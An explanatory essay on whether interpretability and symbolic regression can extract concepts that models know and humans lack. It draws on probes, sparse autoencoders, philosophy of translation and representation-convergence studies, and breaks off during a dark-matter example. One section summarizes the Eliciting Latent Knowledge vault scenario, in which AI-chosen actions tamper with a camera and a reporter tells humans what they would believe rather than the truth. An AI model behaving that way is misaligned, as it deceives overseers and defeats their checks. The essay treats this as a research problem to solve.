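# Can interpretability surface concepts humans lack, and how would we recognize them

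## What it means for a model to know something people do not

Interpretability research studies what trained models have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Most of it looks for things people already understand, such as whether a language model tracks grammar. But some models predict or play games better than any person, so they may have picked up regularities that nobody has put into words. A smaller line of work tries to extract those regularities so that people can learn from them.

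Interpretability researchers hope to extract concepts, which are reusable distinctions or quantities that help whoever has them to predict, explain or act. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term in much the same way and adds that a concept need not have a natural human description. It also notes that there is still little research on concepts that lack one. In this section, a model "knows" a concept if some pattern of activity inside the model tracks the thing in question and the model's later computation uses that pattern. This use of "knows" doesn't imply awareness.

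Researchers have two main routes to such knowledge. Equation discovery is the automated search for short formulas that describe data or a trained model. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute.

### The sets M and H

The usual picture of the problem comes from a 2022 keynote by Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to AIhub's *ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim described two partly overlapping spaces, one containing what humans have a representation for and the other what machines have a representation for. Kim's example from the machine-only region was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators called the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game.

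Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, use H for the space of human knowledge and M for the machine's. M∩H is the knowledge they share, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. They note that superhuman performance does not by itself show that M−H contains anything. A system may outperform people through raw computing power, as a pocket calculator does at long division, through a new way of reasoning over familiar knowledge, or through knowledge people do not yet have. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge.

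The picture is useful but rough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection. A model's concept of sentiment, for example, would not quite match any person's. It is also unclear whose knowledge H contains, since a specialist knows more than a beginner and both keep learning. Schut and colleagues also treat "representation" and "knowledge" as interchangeable, although a network can represent something it never uses, or rely on something false.

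### How a network holds a quantity

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in directions instead, which are fixed weightings of many neurons. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly a direction is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a good approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples.

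An invented case makes this concrete. A merchant sells rectangular metal sheets at 3 euros per square metre plus a handling fee of 2 euros. A network learns to predict the price from width and height alone. Suppose that its last internal layer has two neurons and that training leaves them with these values:

| Sheet (metres) | Price (euros) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × N1 + 0.8 × N2 | −0.8 × N1 + 0.6 × N2 |
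|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 38 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 × 4 | 38 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 × 7 | 23 | −2.2 | 10.4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 × 5 | 77 | 7.0 | 26.0 | 25 | 10 |

Adding the two neurons' activations with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives the exact area of the sheet, though neither neuron gives it alone. Weights of −0.8 and 0.6 give width plus height, which is half the perimeter. The network's output step triples the area and adds 2, and does not use the width-plus-height value.

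The forum essay *what the hell is a representation anyway* borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is whatever carries the representation, like the lines on a map, and the content is what it stands for, like the territory. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is a vehicle, and its content is area. A researcher can find a vehicle without knowing its content.

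A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Given the four sheets with their areas as labels, a linear probe would arrive at the weighting (0.6, 0.8). Given their half-perimeters, it would arrive at (−0.8, 0.6) and do just as well, although the price does not depend on that reading. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also succeed simply because it is flexible enough to fit any labels. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, cites a theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d numbers each. For four sheets and two neurons, ten weights are enough to fit any label, even each buyer's shoe size. From related results, Schut concludes that a flexible enough probe could decode any concept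 from an untrained network. One common precaution is to train the same probe on random labels as well and see how much better it does on the real ones.

Probes have a more basic drawback in the search for new concepts, because whoever supplies the labels must already have the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few active features, drawn from a set that is often several times larger than the number of neurons. Its training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total amount of feature activity. The resulting features have no names, so a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate each one most and proposes a description. Barez and colleagues list several problems with this method. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may rarely or never activate, and an accurate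 reconstruction does not prove that the features match the network's own computation. An SAE would also be poorly suited to the metal sheets example, because the method favours things that are absent from most inputs, and every sheet has an area.

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and watching the output, which is called causal intervention. Suppose we raise the area reading for the 3 × 4 sheet from 12 to 25, the value for the 5 × 5 sheet, and hold the half-perimeter reading fixed. The neurons go from 1.6 and 13.8 to 9.4 and 24.2, and the predicted price rises from 38 to 77 euros. Raising the half-perimeter reading from 7 to 10 instead also changes both neurons, to −0.8 and 15.6, but the predicted price stays at 38. Erasing the area reading makes the network predict 2 euros for every sheet, which is the handling fee alone. Results are rarely this clear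 in a large network, where erasing one concept can damage others. An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the network ignores a representation, because a second pathway may carry the same information.

### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fits the constants of a formula whose form is chosen in advance. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, balancing accuracy against length. PySR, a widely used program, stores formulas as trees of operations and variables. As *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes it, the program randomly changes parts of the trees and keeps the variants that fit better or are more compact. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee the best formula unless P = NP, and practical methods look for good formulas instead.

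The output is a list with the most accurate formula found at each length. For the four sheets, with w for width and h for height, and with only addition, subtraction and multiplication allowed, it would look like this:

| Formula for the price | Symbols | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 | 400.5 |
| 15.3w | 3 | 44.2 |
| 3.12wh | 5 | 0.74 |
| 3wh + 2 | 7 | 0 |

Someone still has to choose a line. PySR scores each formula by how far the logarithm of the error drops per added symbol, which gives 1.1 for the second line and 2.0 for the third. The score for the last line has no upper limit because the error falls to zero, which would not happen with noisy measurements. The choice also takes judgement. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of colliding atomic nuclei, selected its equations from 25 independent runs, required them to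 behave well across the whole range of the data, and broke ties by resemblance to a neural network's predictions.

Researchers can also run the search on parts of a trained network instead of the raw data, which is called symbolic distillation. Applied to the area reading, it would return wh, which has three symbols, counting the multiplication, and no constants. Applied to neuron 1 alone, it would return 0.6wh − 0.8(w + h), which is exact but has no obvious meaning. Distillation works best when one part of the network represents the meaningful quantity separately, and that often depends on how people built the network.

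### Recognizing area without the concept of area

A reader who can measure and multiply, but has never thought of a surface as having a size, could use the formula to price any rectangular sheet at once. The reader might still see the product wh as a merchant's trick. The reader would learn less from the direction, which gives only one number for each of four sheets (12, 12, 7 and 25).

To get from the column to a concept, the reader would have to vary the sheets and watch the reading. Turning a sheet on its side does not change the reading. Doubling one side doubles it, and doubling both sides quadruples it. The 2 × 6 and 1 × 7 sheets have the same perimeter but different readings, so the quantity is not perimeter. Cutting the 2 × 6 sheet into a 2 × 2 and a 2 × 4 piece gives readings of 4 and 8, which add up to the original 12. The reader can then predict, before anyone runs the network,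 that a 4 × 7 sheet should give a reading of 28 and cost 86 euros. Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's worth this way, by how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it.

A reader who passes that test may still not have the concept of area. An L-shaped sheet made up of a 2 × 3 and a 1 × 4 rectangle has no single width and height, so neither the formula nor the network can price it. A reader who has noticed that the quantity can be added up over pieces can work out that the sheet is 10 square metres and costs 32 euros, and may go on to find the same quantity in the paint a wall needs. That reader's concept is then broader than anything in the network, and the reader has worked out part of it independently.

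### Used, true and new

Discussions of machine knowledge often conflate three claims: that the model uses a structure, that the structure is true of the world, and that it is new to people. Each claim requires different evidence.

Causal intervention can show that a network uses a concept, but it gives little evidence that the concept correctly describes the world. Suppose the merchant charges by weight, and every sheet in the training data was one millimetre thick. The network uses area, which predicts every price in that data, but its price for a sheet twice as thick will be far too low. If the merchant does charge by area, the formula 3wh + 2 would describe the pricing rule correctly even if the network calculated prices another way, such as by adding logarithms. Schut concludes that an explanation meant for debugging or safety has to be faithful to the model, while one meant for discovery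 may depart from the model's internals if it captures the real causes in the domain.

A close fit to the data does not show that a formula is correct either. *From Data to Laws* (2026) reports an automated search for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. For a harmonic oscillator, the idealized mass on a spring, the search found the correct energy formula near the best trade-off between length and accuracy. But it also found longer trigonometric expressions that varied even less in the data, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking one of those over the energy formula.

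Whether a concept is new depends on what people already know, so measuring the model can't settle it. Someone has to search the literature or test experts. The network in the merchant example does use area, and it is right to do so if the merchant does charge by area, but the concept isn't new because people have known about area for thousands of years.

### Four ways to lack a concept

People can lack a concept in several senses, the mildest being that they have no word for it. Hewitt and colleagues give the examples of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate. English has neither word, but an English speaker can follow an explanation and learn to spot examples, so for a machine concept of this kind, people mostly need a name.

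A concept may instead be easy to state but still undiscovered. The reader who lacked the concept of area already knew how to multiply but had never multiplied the lengths of a sheet's sides. Equation discovery works best for such concepts because it looks for short statements in symbols people already use.

A statement of the concept may also exist but be too long to use. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at a length that makes the description useless in conversation. At the extreme, a network's calculations, written out in full, describe exactly what it does, but hardly anyone would call reading them understanding. If the merchant replaced the pricing rule with a list of a million unrelated prices, people could look up the price of any sheet but couldn't reason about the list.

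In the strongest sense, a model knows something people do not when people could not grasp the concept even with help. Hewitt and colleagues suggest adversarial examples as a candidate. These are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that alter a model's answer. Hewitt and colleagues also borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A concept outside one person's zone may lie inside another's. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) warn that much of what a model knows may exceed the capacity of the individual talking to it, though that does not necessarily put it beyond a profession working for decades.

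In the strict sense, an alien concept is one that people cannot practically put into human terms, either because the statement would be too long or because they could not understand it. Hewitt and colleagues use "alien" more loosely, for chess ideas from the program AlphaZero that grandmasters later learned. The two strict cases look the same to an observer, who sees only a failed explanation in each, and someone may still find a shorter explanation.

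## Whether machine concepts can be translated into human ones

A failed explanation cannot prove that a concept is alien, so philosophers and AI researchers have looked for general reasons to expect that machine concepts will or will not translate into human ones. Those who doubt that they will expect an ontology mismatch, where a model divides the world into categories that do not match human ones.

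### Counting descriptions

The most general argument for a mismatch is mathematical. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call "xeno-representations". In their notation, M is everything a given model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can interpret. Xeno-representations would be the remainder, M minus H. *Xeno-Interpretability* compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions to show how much room there might be for such representations.

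A network's state at any point in its calculation is its list of activations. Here, a property is any set of states. In the metal sheets example, the states with an area reading above 10 form one property, and a random scatter of states forms another. A description, whether in words, equations or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. With a finite alphabet, we could put every possible string into one numbered list, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. So the describable properties are countable, meaning there are no more of them than there are whole numbers.

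If activations can take any real value, there are infinitely many states. By Cantor's theorem, any set has more subsets than members, so the properties are uncountable and no numbered list of descriptions can include them all. Cantor's method constructs a missing property by pairing each description on the list with a different state. The property includes each paired state exactly when its description does not cover it. It therefore disagrees with every description about at least one state, so nothing on the list describes it. This construction doesn't count as a description in the same language, because it depends on what every string in the language refers to, and the language cannot define that without contradiction.

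The theorem is sound, but real computers store activations with limited precision. If each of the two neurons in the example is stored in 16 bits, the pair has about 4.3 billion possible states. We could write out any property as a yes or no for each state, which would fill about 540 megabytes. Most properties have no description much shorter than this list, since fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that is more than ten bits shorter. Pierucci and colleagues accept that real networks have finitely many states, and conclude that the gap is then one of length and complexity.

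They also accept that most of these properties are arbitrary and play no part in the model's computation, which removes most of the argument's force. The same reasoning would apply to a mercury thermometer. If the height of the mercury can take any real value, there are uncountably many sets of heights that nobody could describe, but nobody concludes that thermometers hold inexpressible concepts. Any property that a real network does use has a finite description, because the network's weights are a finite list of numbers. An example is "states in which 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2 exceeds 10". If that sum tracks area, people who had never thought of area could still write the description down, but they wouldn't know what the sum tracks. Pierucci and colleagues themselves distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Counting properties can't establish whether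 a model uses anything that people can designate but never interpret.

### Searching with human labels

Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger argument about method. If networks can organize information in so many ways, it is odd that researchers keep finding familiar things in them, such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. They compare this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilizations in such a large universe. They argue that most methods start from a human concept. A probe needs examples labelled with the concept. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares single units with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. Researchers who extract "persona vectors" from language models begin by describing a character trait in words. The results are therefore not a fair sample of what models contain.

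Researchers also commonly judge the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by whether someone can describe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that using an SAE assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once. An SAE may therefore miss a concept that takes some other form.

Because of this selection effect, the familiarity of published findings is weak evidence against alien concepts. It isn't evidence for them either, and the examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this feature "violated expectation", but that phrase would only approximate the more specific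 pattern the model tracks.

Pierucci and colleagues also expect the concepts in language models to overlap heavily with human ones, because these models learn mostly from human writing. By that reasoning, models of molecules, smells or physical contact may be a better place to look for concepts humans lack. One of their examples is the Principal Odor Map, a learned arrangement of odour molecules that also predicts how distantly related animal species respond to smells. Researchers can use such a map without having names for its dimensions.

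### Concepts that fit no human category

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, approach the question from the philosophy of language. They call what a word, sentence or output means its content, and content is alien if no human expression has it. Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs into a data-mining system. The system identifies a single factor as responsible and picks out instances of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, in which case people only need to name it. But it might also cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", and investigators would then struggle to work out what kind of thing they were looking for.

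Even then, they would know that the system sorts things by whether they have the factor. They might learn to sort things the same way from examples, or find a category of their own that is close enough. Cappelen and Dever remove this help in another example, where a map-making system is free to redesign its own methods. Over time it adopts stranger projections, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols. Eventually people might not recognize its output as a map.

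These are thought experiments, so they show at most that alien content is possible. The lifespan case is closer to what interpretability researchers study, since a feature also applies to some inputs and not others. If a model's knowledge were organized more like the strange map, a search for features might not reveal it.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways people could deal with alien concepts. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a human content that is similar, overlaps in part or plays a corresponding role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so on some theories they have different kinds of meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand most of what matters. The second is integration, in which people learn to use the alien concept themselves. Defining a word as "whatever makes the system's red light flash" would not achieve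 this, because people would learn nothing new from it.

### The diamond in the vault

A mismatch can cause trouble even when the concept is ordinary. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. A search procedure then picks actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but people watching the footage can't see it.

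The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit all of those answers. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for every point in space recording what is there. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching option. The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two give the same answers unless the footage makes a stolen diamond look safe, in which case the human simulator answers that it is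 safe.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a simplified version of this problem, in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model whose variables differ from people's, and the task is to find how the two sets of variables correspond. Preferring the simpler reporter may not help, because the direct translator gets longer as the two models become more different, while the length of the human simulator depends only on how complicated human thinking is. The translator would have to be longer, for instance, if the predictor described a room in terms of atoms or fields and the question was how many people were in it. Searches for short formulas carry a similar risk, since a preference for brevity can favour the wrong account.

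The report discusses several kinds of mismatch. A predictor might use a deeper physics than people do, which the report considers a helpful picture but an unlikely one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a simple predictor that treats the diamond as a basic object that stays the same over time, and a more complex one that derives this persistence from photons reflecting off stable patterns of atoms. A predictor might also use higher-level ideas, such as principles of sociology that never refer to what individuals believe or want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a model's internal workings are not even recognizable as abstractions.

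None of this requires concepts that people could never grasp. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, assumes that people could understand the missing facts with enough time or AI help, but not with the compute available. On that view, whether a concept counts as alien depends partly on the resources available to explain it. Christiano and colleagues also consider that the true correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, but they don't rely on this because nobody has described how people would recognize it for any model they might be given. Because they look for the worst case, the vault example shows how translation could fail but gives little evidence of how often it would.

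### Many translations or none

The problem of translating machine concepts into human ones has a precedent in philosophy. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage. The linguist can ask further questions, but Quine argued that a rival reading can always be kept by changing how other words are translated. He concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

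The area reading in the metal sheets network has the same ambiguity. It could stand for area, or for the weight of a sheet one millimetre thick, measured in a suitable unit. The network receives only width and height, so neither changing its inputs nor intervening on its activations could distinguish the two. Only facts about thicker sheets could. The case of the two reporters in the vault differs in one respect, because there is a fact about where the diamond is, and one reporter gets it wrong.

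Quine's worry is that there are too many translations, and Donald Davidson rejected the opposite worry, that there might be none. *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme* (Davidson, 1973) argues against the picture of a scheme that organizes some neutral content. Davidson holds that without this picture there is no basis for profound contrasts between schemes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson associates conceptual schemes with sets of languages that people can translate into one another. A truly different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

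An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. According to Davidson, the only way to start is to assume that most of what they believe is true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If this never produced a translation, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the speakers' noises were a language. So nobody could have grounds to judge that others had radically different concepts.

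Cappelen and Dever have two replies. First, an interpreter might complete the procedure without reaching an interpretation. We might see that some activity is intelligent and sorts objects into classes, but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, the interpreter might be unable to start the procedure with an AI system, because it relies on beliefs and desires or on rational action, which the system may not have.

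Unlike linguists, interpretability researchers can use causal interventions to show that a representation affects the computation, even if no one can translate it. A follower of Davidson could answer that this reveals a mechanism but leaves open whether it means anything. Cappelen and Dever take a version of this objection seriously. They imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, on the grounds that quartz crystals in certain places are how rocks mean things. That person would have to explain why the crystals should mean anything at all.

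Researchers can leave much of this dispute open and still discover useful concepts. A reusable quantity that helps people predict is worth having even if philosophers disagree about whether it had a meaning inside the network. Davidson's argument is also most convincing against the possibility that translation fails completely, and much weaker against the possibility that a model shares most of its concepts with people and has a few that they lack.

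### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who use "alien" in the strict sense, conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no concepts that are both alien and vital to their behaviour. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Both forms apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves for others to define.

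Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no arguments for the conjecture. They stress its importance, since mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if most important model behaviour were beyond human understanding. That is a reason to test the conjecture and to want it to be true, but it doesn't show that the conjecture is true.

The idea draws on the work of the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand anything that other such minds understand. But carrying out a network's calculations by hand is not the same as understanding them, which weakens the comparison. The principle holds only if there are explanations much shorter than the calculation, and nobody has proved that there are. It also needs a way to measure what counts as "important". A short explanation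 might account for 95 per cent of a chess program's decisions and miss the 5 per cent that make it stronger than any person.

### Learners of the same world

Another reason for optimism about translation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, so a small amount of information is enough to predict its distant effects. A balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what matters about it from a few quantities, such as its volume, pressure and temperature. Collisions between the molecules quickly scramble the rest of the information. The hypothesis also holds that a wide range of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same summaries, because the summaries depend on the world and not on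 the learner.

If that is right, people should already know most machine concepts or be able to learn them once somebody points them out. But much depends on what a system can observe and what it has to predict. A model trained to predict individual collisions would benefit from keeping details that a person across the room can ignore. A summary can also exist in the world long before people find it, as temperature did, so the hypothesis allows for new concepts while making alien ones less likely.

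Comparing trained networks provides some evidence on whether learners converge. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers have since disputed how to measure such convergence.

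Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reran the test on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They used two kinds of score. A local score counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours (ten in 1,023). A global score, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items.

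Gröger and colleagues found that global similarity scores rise for reasons unrelated to agreement between representations. Larger models have more activations per layer, which alone raises the similarity between unrelated representations when the number of items is fixed. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger's team shuffled the items in one model so that images and texts no longer matched, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only what exceeded the chance level. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The team concluded that models' representations are converging on which items are close to each other but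 not on how far apart they are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match across layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best-match score changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

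Shi and colleagues also show that neighbour scores depend on the size of the test set. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. This explains at least part of the steep drop in overlap that *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, reported on larger sets. Models may therefore agree on rough groupings but differ on finer ones, and new concepts could well be among the finer ones.

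Even full convergence between models would not settle whether people can understand their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could converge on a distinction that people still have no description for. The networks in these experiments also learned from photographs people took and texts people wrote, so some of the agreement may come from human choices. Shared neighbours show which items belong together but not what they have in common. The investigators face roughly this problem when the data-mining system points to patients, birds and a high-pressure system.

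### Interpretability as models improve

The answer may also change as models become more capable. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum essay by Evan Hubinger, describes a curve that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses to relate a model's interpretability to its capability. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer and more like human ones. Olah gave the example of the image classifier InceptionV1, which is more interpretable than the earlier AlexNet. He expected interpretability to fall again around human-level performance, as models begin to use concepts that are still clear but increasingly alien.

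Olah left open the possibility that people could learn such concepts. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, would fall on the curve. Olah said any answer would be "wild speculation" without studying the program, but thought that it must have abstractions that human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He wrote that the downward slope would consist of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to understand. Hubinger thought that the decline might disappear if people had AI help, in which case the curve would depend partly on the interpreter.

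The evidence for the curve was thin and came mostly from image classifiers. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later forum post, asks whether the dip in the middle exists for language models. In a review of the essay, the researcher Daniel Filan objected that a network's concepts may look human even when no one knows how the network builds them. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be simple for the system that has it but hard to recover from outside. People understand their own concepts easily, but neuroscientists can't work out the details from the brain's wiring. Go players had by then learned a great deal by watching strong programs play, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining a program's internals.

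### What each view predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about attempts to extract concepts. Any concept that has been published in words or as a formula was translatable, so no number of successes can show that untranslatable concepts are rare. Failures are ambiguous too, because the method may have been poor or the model may not have held anything worth extracting.

| View | What extraction attempts should find | What would count against it |
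|---|---|---|
| Xeno-representations | Stable structures that reliably affect the output but resist description, mainly in searches that begin without labels | Label-free searches whose important features people can soon describe |
| Alien content | Human descriptions that capture part of a machine concept, and categories that people learn from examples before they can define them | Exact definitions in existing vocabulary, case after case |
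| Ontology mismatch, as in the vault | Explanations that fit every case people can check and fail on cases they can't | Explanations fitted to easy cases that later prove correct on hard ones |
| Quine's indeterminacy | Several explanations that fit the model equally well | Little, since a rival explanation might always be found later |
| Davidson's argument | Local gaps in translation, never a recognizable set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable | Very little, since a follower could class any apparent exception as mere mechanism |
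| Explanatory optimism | An unexplained share of important behaviour that shrinks with effort and better tools | A large share that stays unexplained despite long effort |
| Natural abstractions | The same few quantities in different networks trained on the same system | Equally accurate networks that rely on unrelated quantities |
| Platonic hypothesis | Growing agreement between capable models on the whole pattern of similarities | Agreement that stays local under a fair correction for size |
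| Aristotelian hypothesis | Shared groupings of examples, with distances that differ from model to model | Groupings that differ too, or distances that turn out to match |
| Olah's curve | Muddled concepts in weak models, familiar ones near human level, and clear but hard-to-learn ones beyond it | Superhuman models whose concepts are no harder to learn than those of weaker ones |

Successfully translating one concept is compatible with most of these views, so it matters how much of the model's advantage that concept explains. If people using a short formula extracted from a network can predict as well as the network does, little is left that could be alien. If the network still predicts much better, the rest of its advantage may come from noise it has fitted, familiar knowledge the formula omits, or something nobody has yet translated.

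## A dark matter formula extracted from a graph network

About 85 per cent of the matter in the Universe is dark matter, which collects in clumps called halos. Galaxies form inside halos, so cosmologists want to predict a halo's properties from the other halos nearby. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a problem of this kind and used symbolic distillation to extract a short formula from it. They could then compare this formula with the network and with a hand-designed formula.

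### Messages and forces

Cranmer and colleagues chose a graph network, which represents a system as objects with links between them and splits the computation between two ordinary neural networks. The first, called the edge function, takes the properties of both objects in a linked pair and produces a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each object. The second, called the node function, uses this total and the object's own properties to make a prediction.

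Newtonian mechanics has the same layout. A force acts between each pair of bodies, the forces on a body add up, and dividing the total by the body's mass gives its acceleration. Building this layout into a network gives it an inductive bias towards solutions in which objects influence each other in pairs.

The messages don't have to be forces, though. The standard network in these experiments had 100 numbers in each message and could spread information across them in many ways. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, so that training minimized the prediction error plus 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a message, averaged over messages. With this penalty, any number that does little to improve the predictions shrinks towards zero.

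We can expect forces to appear once the messages are small enough, for a mathematical reason. Suppose mass can be ignored and a network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. The node function must then turn one neighbour's message into the force from that neighbour, and the sum of two neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. Applying the function to the sum of the messages must therefore give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. The only continuous functions with this property are linear. If a message also has as many numbers as the force has components, the function is reversible, and each message is the true force in different coordinates, perhaps rotated or stretched.

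### Fitting one part at a time

After training, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of the edge function, keeping only the most variable number in the message. They used Eureqa, a symbolic regression program, to search for formulas that reproduced this number from the inputs. They did the same for the node function and replaced the two neural networks with the formulas. Finally, they refitted the constants to the original data, since small errors from the two rounds of fitting would otherwise add up.

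Fitting the parts separately makes the search far smaller. Suppose the task is to predict one number from a series of 100 measurements, and the true rule applies a function g to each measurement, adds up the results, and applies a second function f to the total. Suppose each function has a billion candidate formulas. A search on the raw data has to test 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs, because a correct g predicts poorly without a correct f. A trained network with this structure supplies inputs and outputs for each function, so a search can test each candidate on its own, for a total of 10⁹ + 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁹ tests. At a million tests per second, searching the pairs would take about 32,000 years, and searching the functions separately would take about 33 minutes.

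Real programs try only some of the candidates, but they still do poorly on the larger problem. When the team ran Eureqa directly on simulations of several bodies, it returned meaningless formulas that fitted the data poorly.

Like PySR, Eureqa returns a list of formulas of increasing complexity, which is roughly the number of symbols. Cranmer and colleagues chose from the list with the same score that PySR uses:

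score = ln(error of the next simpler formula ÷ error of this formula) ÷ added complexity

The formulas below come from one of their tests, in which particles in two dimensions attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical displacements between two particles, r is the distance between them, and m is the neighbour's mass.

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Mean absolute error | Score |
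|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8x/r² | 8 | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| −15.6mx/r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (y − 15.6mx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
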